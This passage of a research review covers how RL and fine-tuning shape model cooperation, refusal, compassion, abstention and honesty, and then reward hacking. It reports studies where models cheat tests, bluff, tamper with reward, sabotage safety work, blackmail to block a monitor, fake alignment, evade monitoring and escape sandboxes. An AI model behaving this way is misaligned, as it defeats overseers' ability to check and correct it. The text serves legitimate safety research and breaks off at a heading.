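A model's developer and generation mattered far more in Affonso's results. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Over a similar period, cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Both companies were training heavily on mathematics and code, so that training alone can't explain the opposite trends. Affonso suspects that differences in the companies' alignment training explain them, but the study surveyed only finished models and can't confirm this.

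Several experiments suggest that reasoning models play games more strategically than other models, which can help or hurt cooperation depending on the situation. *SODE* (2026) describes reasoning models that often worked out the payoff of a single round and defected, but cooperated steadily with generous partners when the prompt stressed the long run. Models without reasoning barely changed how they played. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more to their partner's strategy than older models without reasoning did. They also cooperated every time in a game where cooperation was the best move, which the older models had not always recognised. However, the newer models differ from the older ones in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain these results.

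Models can also reason strategically when they have nothing to gain from it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports on agents that could help one another without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever reasoned about withholding help but still did badly because it wasn't competent enough at the task, so a poor joint result doesn't always mean that a model is selfish.

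The best evidence on training comes from testing the same models at each stage. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven families of open models, comparing the base model with the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training or RL. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. In the public goods game, with payoffs that favoured contributing, base models contributed 59.8% of the time, fine-tuned models 43.2% and the final versions 42.2%, so most of the fall came during supervised fine-tuning.

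The team also varied how many past rounds the models could see. Increasing the number from two to forty lowered cooperation across six games by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 in fine-tuned models and 11 in the final versions. Fine-tuning again accounts for most of the difference between the base and final models.

Base models may look more generous than they are. When contributing became much less attractive, their contribution rate fell only from 59.8% to 57.2%, while the final versions' rate fell from 42.2% to 31.4%. A player who ignored the payoffs and chose at random would contribute half the time, so some of the cooperation lost between the base and final versions may have been inattention to the payoffs. One of the seven families, DeepSeekMath, finished with RL on mathematics. The averages combine it with models that learned from human preferences, so they don't isolate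 the effect of the mathematics training.

Training on economics has a clearer effect on how models play these games. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on economics problems with fine-tuning and then RL, which raised its accuracy on such problems from 48.3% to 63.0%. In games it had not trained on, its play moved towards the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. In a single round of a public goods game, that means contributing nothing. A model trained this way might therefore treat a request to share as an economics problem, though the experiment did not test whether it became less generous outside the games.

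Given these studies, RL on checkable tasks is unlikely to have one fixed effect on cooperation. Step-by-step reasoning can lead a model to work out that selfish choices would score higher, but whether it acts on this seems to depend on the prompt and the rest of its training. A direct test would be to train one model with a long RL run on mathematics and have it play the same games before and after, with the same length of reasoning.

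### Refusal of harmful requests

Refusal is also a learned habit, and later training can weaken it. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that even harmless fine-tuning data, such as common collections of helpful answers, made models less safe. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning on general chat, helpful answers and code, and found that code weakened safety least. A plausible reason is that programming requests have little in common with the requests a model has learned to refuse.

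Two 2025 studies of reasoning training seem to contradict each other. Researchers at Amazon reported that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improved reasoning while the models' scores on safety tests held steady or rose. Yong and Bach found that open reasoning models complied with harmful requests more often after training on harmless mathematics and code. The models often identified a request as harmful in their written reasoning, then assumed an innocent purpose for it.

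Differences in training method probably explain much of the disagreement. The Amazon team studied RL that starts from a model with safety training, and its mathematical guarantee applies when training penalises the model for drifting from that starting point. The models in Yong and Bach's study had learned to reason at least partly by imitating another model's solutions. Imitation also did more damage than RL in Huan's experiments, though those did not test refusal.

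Long reasoning could add another risk, because a model might reason its way out of a refusal that it would have given immediately. Yong and Bach found that a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data largely prevented this. That is reassuring for developers who train refusal alongside mathematics, as Reflection did for Beam, but less so for anyone who downloads a safe model and trains it further on technical data alone. The Amazon result also doesn't fully cover RL runs without the drift penalty.

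### Compassion after coding and helpfulness training

One experiment suggests that training on coding data can change a model's values less than training on data meant to make it helpful. The experiment builds on earlier work in which training on documents about animal welfare changed a model's answers to moral questions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that such documents also increased compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. The increase remained after later instruction training.

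Seawell and colleagues started with a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 coding examples. They trained two more copies with RL on 1,500 prompts of each kind. A judge model then scored the copies' answers to questions involving animals, such as how a farmer should manage wild horses, and to broader moral reasoning questions.

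| Later training | Animal compassion, English | Moral reasoning, English | Moral reasoning, three languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.2% | 58.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning on helpfulness | 35.7% | 46.4% | 52.3% |
| Fine-tuning on code | 65.2% | 71.9% | 51.2% |
| RL on helpfulness | 15.4% | – | 28.0% |
| RL on code | 30.3% | – | 25.9% |

After fine-tuning, the coding model showed about as much compassion as the original. They differed by 5 points on 30 questions, which could easily be chance. The helpfulness model lost much of its compassion. Asked about the wild horses, it described culling, fences, permits and costs. The coding model also put culling first, but raised the ethical problem and suggested fertility control and rehoming.

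The difference held in other languages, at 48.6% for the coding model and 22.9% for the helpfulness model, although all the fine-tuning data was in English. This fits the persona account, in which a correct program is weak evidence of its author's character. Seawell and colleagues offer the related explanation that helpfulness training changes the internal representations used in moral judgement, while coding training mostly leaves them alone, but they did not measure these representations.

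A serious alternative explanation is that low-quality helpfulness data made the model worse overall. The collection, Dolly, contains typing errors and factual mistakes, and the model trained on it scored 22% on the animal test's control questions, compared with 56% for the original model and 78% for the coding model. The Dolly model's answer about the horses was also much shorter, which left less room for ethical considerations.

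The RL results support a weaker claim. RL on coding data preserved more compassion than RL on helpfulness data, but it still halved the original score. The two runs used different reward models, so the gap could come from the graders rather than the data. Both runs also provide little evidence about RLVR on code, because neither used a program to check the answers.

The evidence for a gap in moral reasoning is weaker than the evidence for a gap in compassion. The two fine-tuned models were 25.5 points apart on the English questions, but the gap vanished on a larger test that combined English, Malay and Hindi. Seawell and colleagues attribute this mainly to Hindi, which the coding model used more often and wrote badly. But poor Hindi can't explain why the gap was only 2.8 points on the larger test's English questions.

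These results all come from one small model and concern one value that developers rarely train for. The experiment also lacked a third kind of data, such as mathematics or random web pages, so it can't show whether code protects compassion or this particular helpfulness data damages it.

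## How right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess

A model can also decline a request because it doesn't know the answer or because the question leaves out something essential. Researchers call this abstaining. If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, it is more useful to ask for the weight than to make up a dose. Ordinary RLVR gives a model no reason to abstain, because its grader rewards only correct answers.

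### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. If a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, then answering scores p on average and abstaining always scores 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at a four-option question scores 0.25 on average.

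If abstaining scores *a* points instead of 0, answering gives a higher average score only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *a*. With *a* = 0.5, a model with a 40% chance of being right averages 0.4 points by answering and 0.5 by abstaining, so it does better to abstain. With a 60% chance, it does better to answer.

A grader can also penalise errors. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, the average reward for answering is

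p − λ(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p > λ / (1 + λ). For a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t, the penalty must be t / (1 − t). That comes to 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Paying for abstention and penalising errors amount to the same thing. Doubling the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 and subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and −1, and standard GRPO makes identical updates under either set, because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

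GRPO can also penalise abstentions under right-or-wrong grading. Suppose a model writes four responses to a hard question, and two are abstentions, one is a wrong guess and one is a lucky guess. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so training reinforces the lucky guess and discourages the honest abstentions exactly as much as the wrong answer. If both guesses are wrong, all four responses earn 0 and there is no update, so training never corrects guesses on questions the model always gets wrong.

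The same incentive affects how developers choose between models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might score it below an answer containing made-up facts. The researchers propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, much as some exams that deduct marks for errors do in their instructions.

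### Evidence that RLVR reduces abstention

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models with RL on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it declined 8%, and the other three models declined 1% or less.

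The team then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a key fact, and repeated the training. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Each cell in the table shows the result of ordinary RL first, then the result with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | School problems solved | Competition problems solved |
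| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 90%, 88% | 55%, 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 90%, 85% | 57%, 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 83%, 79% | 15%, 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 80%, 80% | 57%, 47% |

The repair worked well for three of the models and carried over to factual questions, though the training contained only mathematics. But all the factual questions in the tests were unanswerable, so a model that had started declining every factual question would have scored just as well. The models also received no reward for saying "I don't know" to a problem that had an answer, however hard it was, so the training taught them to recognise defective questions but not to admit when they couldn't solve a sound one.

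*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Both had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, so that comparison is weak evidence about RLVR's effect. The checkpoints of Tülu 3 are better evidence. Its later training as a whole improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the RLVR stage reduced it.

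The models in that study often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) suggests that this is fairly easy to change. The method trains a model on a single unanswerable question to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself given a two-sentence instruction to abstain when appropriate. Afterwards, the model overrode its doubts almost ten times less often. It could apparently already recognise a missing premise, and the training changed how it responded to one.

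### When a model learns to bluff

Rewarding a model for claims that a grader can't check can teach it to bluff. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether short Python programs were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program failed, which a checker could confirm, or it could answer "correct", which tests can never fully confirm. The model therefore received a fixed reward, b, for every "correct" answer, and a different reward, r, for a "buggy" answer with an input that made the program fail.

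On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the model finds a working input, which happens with probability p. Honesty should therefore survive when

p · r / b > 1

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter coding model after 100 training steps, with b at 0.3 throughout. Before RL, the model's inputs worked 73.5% of the time.

| r | p · r / b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
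| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.39 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.82 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.23 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

Just below the threshold, the model stopped reporting bugs altogether. At a ratio of 3 it went wrong in the opposite direction and called more than half of the correct programs buggy. The run at 1.25 fell to 0% before it began to recover, which the simple condition does not predict. The fuller condition is

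p̃ · r / b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from programs that really are correct. On those programs "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it makes the verdict more likely on buggy programs too. For this task

κ = s · W_correct / W_buggy

Each W measures how undecided the model still is about that kind of program. It is the sum of h(1 − h), where h is the probability of answering "buggy". The factor s is how much an update on correct programs changes the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy programs. At the start κ was about 1, which doubled the ratio needed for honesty to rise immediately. κ shrinks as the model becomes sure about the correct programs.

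The race in the title is between bluffs crowding out honest attempts and honest attempts getting better. On a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate, so the model earned no extra reward for improving. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed into bluffing, while five of the runs with the checker stayed honest or recovered.

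On the easier version of the logic task, a simple classifier fitted to the model's activations before RL could still tell true claims from false ones after the collapse, so the activations still encoded the distinction even though the model's answers no longer reflected it. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many results came from single runs, but in all seven conditions tested, no run that started above a ratio of 1 ended in collapse.

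### How Beam learned to abstain

A better reward may not be enough if a model never says "I don't know", because RL then has no examples of that response to reinforce. This may be why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which rarely declined to answer, barely changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable. It learned to decline only when the share was raised to 30%.

Beam also rarely declined to answer at first, so Reflection introduced abstentions through fine-tuning before RL. The examples came from an earlier version of Beam because models differ in what they know. Examples from a more knowledgeable model would have taught Beam to answer questions it could only guess at. Reflection sampled 16 responses from the earlier version to each question at each of six levels of reasoning effort. It took abstentions from questions the earlier version never got right and correct answers from questions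 it never got wrong. The examples made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning set.

In RL, Beam answered short factual questions from memory, such as what year the photographer Herman Leonard opened a studio in Greenwich Village. A judge model compared each answer with a reference and gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. These questions made up only about 3% of the RL mixture. The team sorted candidate questions into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each, so that Beam practised both answering and declining.

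Beam made fewer confident errors as training went on, while its accuracy on questions it already knew stayed about the same. Before RL, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions it declined at low effort. RL reduced that share to 12%. The training taught Beam no new facts, and the benefit came from fewer wrong answers rather than more right ones.

An earlier version of the reward had five levels. From best to worst, they were a confident correct answer, a hedged correct answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The judge had to infer confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit that. Suppose the levels were worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the model found a phrasing that the judge read as confident when the answer was right and as hedged when it was wrong. A guess with probability p of being right would then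 score 0.25 + 0.75p on average. That beats abstaining whenever p is above one third, although the reward was meant to discourage guessing when p is below one half.

Reflection went back to three levels, penalised responses that gave several answers, and scored a hedged answer as an abstention. A hedged guess now scores 0.5 whether it is right or wrong, so adding "I think" can't make a guess score higher than declining. This scoring also leaves Beam free to offer a tentative answer, which is often more useful than "I don't know".

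### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of inferring confidence from wording, a grader can ask for a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer along with q, its stated probability of being right. The reward was

correct − (q − correct)²

where correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to p². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly. With a 30% chance of being right, an honest model earns 0.09 on average, while one that states 90% loses 0.27.

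The logarithmic score, another standard measure, also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no limit, so a model can sometimes do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. With a 50% chance of being right, an honest model would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would get 0 if it deliberately answered wrongly and stated a confidence of zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. They tested it on those questions and on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0.40 means a gap of 40 percentage points.

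| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL with the confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR made the model's confidence less reliable on other tasks, whereas the new reward nearly halved the original calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Still, the remaining gap of 21 points is large for anyone relying on the model's stated confidence, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. In a version trained on mathematics, seeding the model by fine-tuning it on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty improved calibration on other tasks but lowered accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%.

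A stated probability also doesn't settle whether the model should answer. Someone playing a quiz may want a guess that has a 30% chance of being right, but a pharmacist will not. *Beam*'s fixed reward of 0.5 applies the same standard to everyone. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks.

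### The cost of abstaining too often

Penalising errors heavily can train a model to avoid them by abstaining on almost every question. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with a penalty for errors. The model was right 70.1% of the time at the start, so answering would increase its average reward if the penalty was below 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34. With a penalty of about 0.6, it abstained on 1–3% of held-out problems. With a penalty of about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

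The calculation at the start of this section treats each question separately. A model following it would have kept answering the problems it always solved, but this one learned something closer to a single policy for the whole set. This kind of collapse is hard to reverse, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses it mathematically. When every response abstains, all earn the same reward, so RL has no difference in reward to learn from. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may not pull the model back either.

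Milder cases also make models less useful. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models that developers had fine-tuned to answer questions using retrieved documents and to abstain from unanswerable ones. One of them, a 3-billion-parameter model, correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. Other models correctly answered 65.7% of the answerable questions it declined, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions, so the ones it declined were only slightly harder than average.

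### Advice and long tasks

Calibration carries over to some extent to other question-answering tasks, but those tasks also had short answers that a grader could mark right or wrong. Advice about whether to leave a job has no reference answer, and much of the uncertainty is about the person asking. A good adviser might be sure about the notice period, unsure about the job market and unable to judge the person's savings without asking. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for a whole response can't teach a model to separate these levels of confidence. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are incomplete, since people also express uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions.

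Reflection addressed part of this by removing example conversations in which the model guessed at current facts, or at data it had no tool to look up, instead of admitting it didn't know. But Reflection's calibration questions were all short and factual, so Beam's improvement on them doesn't show that its advice became better calibrated.

Small chances of error add up over a long task. If an agent has a 97% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and the steps are independent, it has only about a 54% chance of completing the whole task without error. An agent that considers its confidence one step at a time would never see a reason to stop. It would need to track how its uncertainty builds up across the steps and report the total at the end.

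Training on such tasks often gives an agent little reason to admit that it is stuck. In Beam's general tool-use tasks, a response scored 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. An agent that got stuck and admitted it would usually have scored the same 0 as one that falsely claimed to have finished.

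## What happens when the check can be cheated

An agent that is stuck can admit it or falsely claim to have finished, but it can also turn to reward hacking. If the tests have a flaw, the agent can get full marks by passing them without doing the work, and RL reinforces this like any other success.

### A test only stands in for the task

Suppose a prompt asks for a program that sorts any list of names, and the grader tests the program on three lists. A program that sorts correctly gets a reward of 1, but so does one that returns stored answers for those three lists and can't sort any others. Other exploits interfere with the check so that it reports success whatever the program does.

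GRPO rewards an exploit most on tasks the model can't otherwise solve. If one response in a group of 16 cheats successfully and the other 15 try honestly and fail, the cheat gets an advantage of +3.87 and each honest attempt gets −0.26. If the honest attempts all succeed too, the cheat gets an advantage of zero. The worst training tasks are therefore broken ones that nobody can solve honestly, because only cheating earns a reward on them.

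To measure cheating, researchers need a better check than the one the model is trying to pass. EleutherAI, an open research group, built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable check and one secure check. The gap between a model's scores on the exploitable and secure checks indicates how much it cheats. This gap can overstate cheating, because an honest attempt with a bug can pass an exploitable check and fail the secure one.

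Models differ a lot in how readily they learn to cheat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four test games without being told to. But the Qwen 3 models that EleutherAI trained learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When told to look, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%, so the ability to cheat is evidently separate from the inclination to do it.

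### From cheating on code to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also behaves worse elsewhere. They taught a pretrained model about some exploits, either through synthetic documents or hints in the prompt. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those exploits.

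The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When it worked as a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Two of the evaluations reappear in later studies. In one, a company is about to install a monitor that can detect misalignment, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In the other, the model is a trading assistant whose programme will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it could fabricate a violation.

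Ordinary safety training only partly fixed the misalignment. After RLHF on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

Three remedies worked. The first was to prevent the model from cheating, and the second was to make the safety training more varied, so that it covered more than chat. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This reduced the final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of its attempts.

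The synthetic documents make the experiment harder to interpret. In an earlier Anthropic study, Hu, Wright and colleagues' *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat, without showing how to cheat, could increase or decrease a model's cheating. Such documents might also teach a model what sort of AI cheats, which could affect what else it learns from cheating.

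### How permission changes the lesson

According to the persona account, permission to cheat makes a model better behaved because the cheating then fits an obedient character rather than a dishonest one who goes against the developer's wishes. Similarly, GPT-4o stayed largely aligned when users had asked for the insecure code.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested the method with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small Qwen model on coding examples that all contained reward hacks, with an instruction encouraging the hack, and removed the instruction afterwards. The model cheated less and wrote correct solutions more often than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also did better than before training, probably because it still learned from the hacked examples how to write correct syntax and follow a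 request. Four other instructions, unrelated to cheating, worked much worse. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues independently developed the same method and published it under the same title.

Inoculation prompting can sharply separate a model's behaviour in training from its behaviour in use. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of attempts with the training instruction and almost never without it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

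But the right prompt can still bring the bad behaviour back. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three open models on harmful advice, using a version of the method that mixes in good examples. When a user typed the training prompt, 12–32% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found that sentences structured like the training prompt can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite.

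Africa and Holmes tried to close this gap by replacing the English prompt with a new token, which they removed before deployment so that no user could type it. The rate then fell to at most 8%. This hides the behaviour rather than deleting it, and an attacker with access to the model's parameters could recover part of it in two of the three models. The technique failed for flattery and harassment.

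The evidence for inoculation prompting is less encouraging in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. Africa and Holmes cite Wong and colleagues (2026), who found that it gave only partial protection against reward hacking. They also cite Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the effect to the model associating what it learns with any fixed training prompt, whether or not the prompt permits the behaviour. Wichers's results with unrelated instructions suggest that the prompt's wording matters too, but how much each factor contributes is unsettled.

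### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers can't train Claude or use Anthropic's production tasks, so they have had to recreate the experiment with openly available materials. Golechha, Black and Bloom did this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on competitive programming problems with three known exploits. The models learned about the exploits from hints in the prompt or from about 70,000 synthetic documents, the same two methods used in the original experiment.

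Most of the models learned to cheat, but they became misaligned much less consistently. The table shows how often selected models misbehaved after learning to cheat. The open questions come from the insecure-code experiment.

| Model and source of its knowledge | Open questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B, hints | 1.3% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, hints | 2.1% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
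| Olmo 32B, hints | 1.2% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Nearly all the misconduct appeared in the two scenarios where the model acts as an agent. Two runs of the same recipe could differ by 26 points. The figures cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Golechha and colleagues used a judge with a stricter standard for misalignment, which counted confused or evasive answers as aligned. Some of the misalignment also came before the cheating. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents alone raised it before any RL, an effect MacDiarmid's team had not seen.

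Inoculation prompting did not clearly help in this replication. Olmo 7B learned to cheat fastest when the prompt encouraged it, and the highest rates in the two agent scenarios came from runs with inoculation prompts. The team ran that comparison with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have weakened the effect they were looking for. In other runs, a larger penalty was associated with less misalignment but more misleading reasoning, in which the model appeared to work on the problem honestly and then cheated.

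Another 2026 experiment left out both the documents and the hints. The researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with RL alone on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. Both models found exploits on their own and cheated more often in unfamiliar environments, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet they showed almost no new misconduct on Anthropic's six misalignment tests or in long audits. The researchers also tried the reverse of inoculation, telling GPT-OSS during training that cheating was unsafe and unacceptable. It kept cheating but still did not become broadly misaligned.

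*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a result much closer to Anthropic's. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, and they described the exploits in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt, the model cheated just as much by the end, but it scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

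A further experiment tested whether documents could have the same effect as the prompt. Before RL, the model trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. It began to speak well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But after RL it was more misaligned, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

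In a further test, documents did steer what the model learned from cheating. They linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model did not make. After learning to cheat, the model gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model picks up in pretraining. Their documents totalled 200 million tokens, far fewer than in a pretraining run, so a larger collection might work better.

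### Why the results differ

How a model learns about exploits may matter most. Documents and hints present reward hacking as a known kind of behaviour, often with a judgement attached. A model that finds exploits by itself during RL may learn only those exploits. This would explain why the experiment without documents or hints found so little misalignment, though it differed from the others in several ways.

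Researchers disagree about how the variety of exploits affects what a model learns. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model with only three exploits to learn can memorise them, and that more variety would force it to learn a general disposition to cheat. The RL-only experiment had far more variety and found less misalignment. Its researchers suggest that many different exploits might instead teach a model a set of separate tricks, without a single idea of itself as a cheat. A direct test would give the same model three exploits in one run and thirty in another.

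The starting model could also matter. GPT-OSS and Kimi can become broadly misaligned, as they did when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples. But Claude may associate cheating with wrongdoing more strongly than they do, or have a more consistent character across tasks, so that a change in one area spreads further. Golechha and colleagues propose testing this by training an open model's character before RL.

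Published results may also make the effect look more common than it is, because failed attempts are less visible. In a discussion of the RL-only experiment, one researcher mentioned several failed, unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment through RL.

### Anthropic's flawed training tasks

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a test that used flaws from the company's own training rather than a few chosen exploits. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments. Models had cheated in some of these during earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be exploited.

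The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even when that meant doing harm. In cybersecurity simulations, it broke out of its isolated test environment and attacked other systems. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The trained model also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building bioweapons to get a high score from a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

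That comparison is good evidence that the extra training caused the change, since the two versions of the model differed only in that training. It doesn't show how much damage a few bad tasks would do in a production run, where most tasks are sound and other training teaches good conduct. Anthropic found that adding environments designed to teach alignment substantially reduced the cheating.

The misbehaviour may be hard to find with general tests. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model could look largely normal on broad safety evaluations. In that respect it is more like the RL-only models, which cheated often but otherwise seemed ordinary, than the models that praised Nazis after training on insecure code.

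Anthropic disclosed several faults in its real training at the same time. In February 2026, it discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding more and more disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from an earlier checkpoint after changing the environments.

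By spring, the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their private reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. That figure includes broken and misconfigured tasks, so the share that a model could cheat was smaller. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

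The experiment was part of Anthropic's response to incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed, but does not consider them the only cause. It later investigated why the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, which was one of the faults involved. In September it reported that it had found no single root cause, and that this tendency did not become more common during the RL runs it examined. The link between cheating in training and these incidents therefore remains a hypothesis.

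### How often current models cheat

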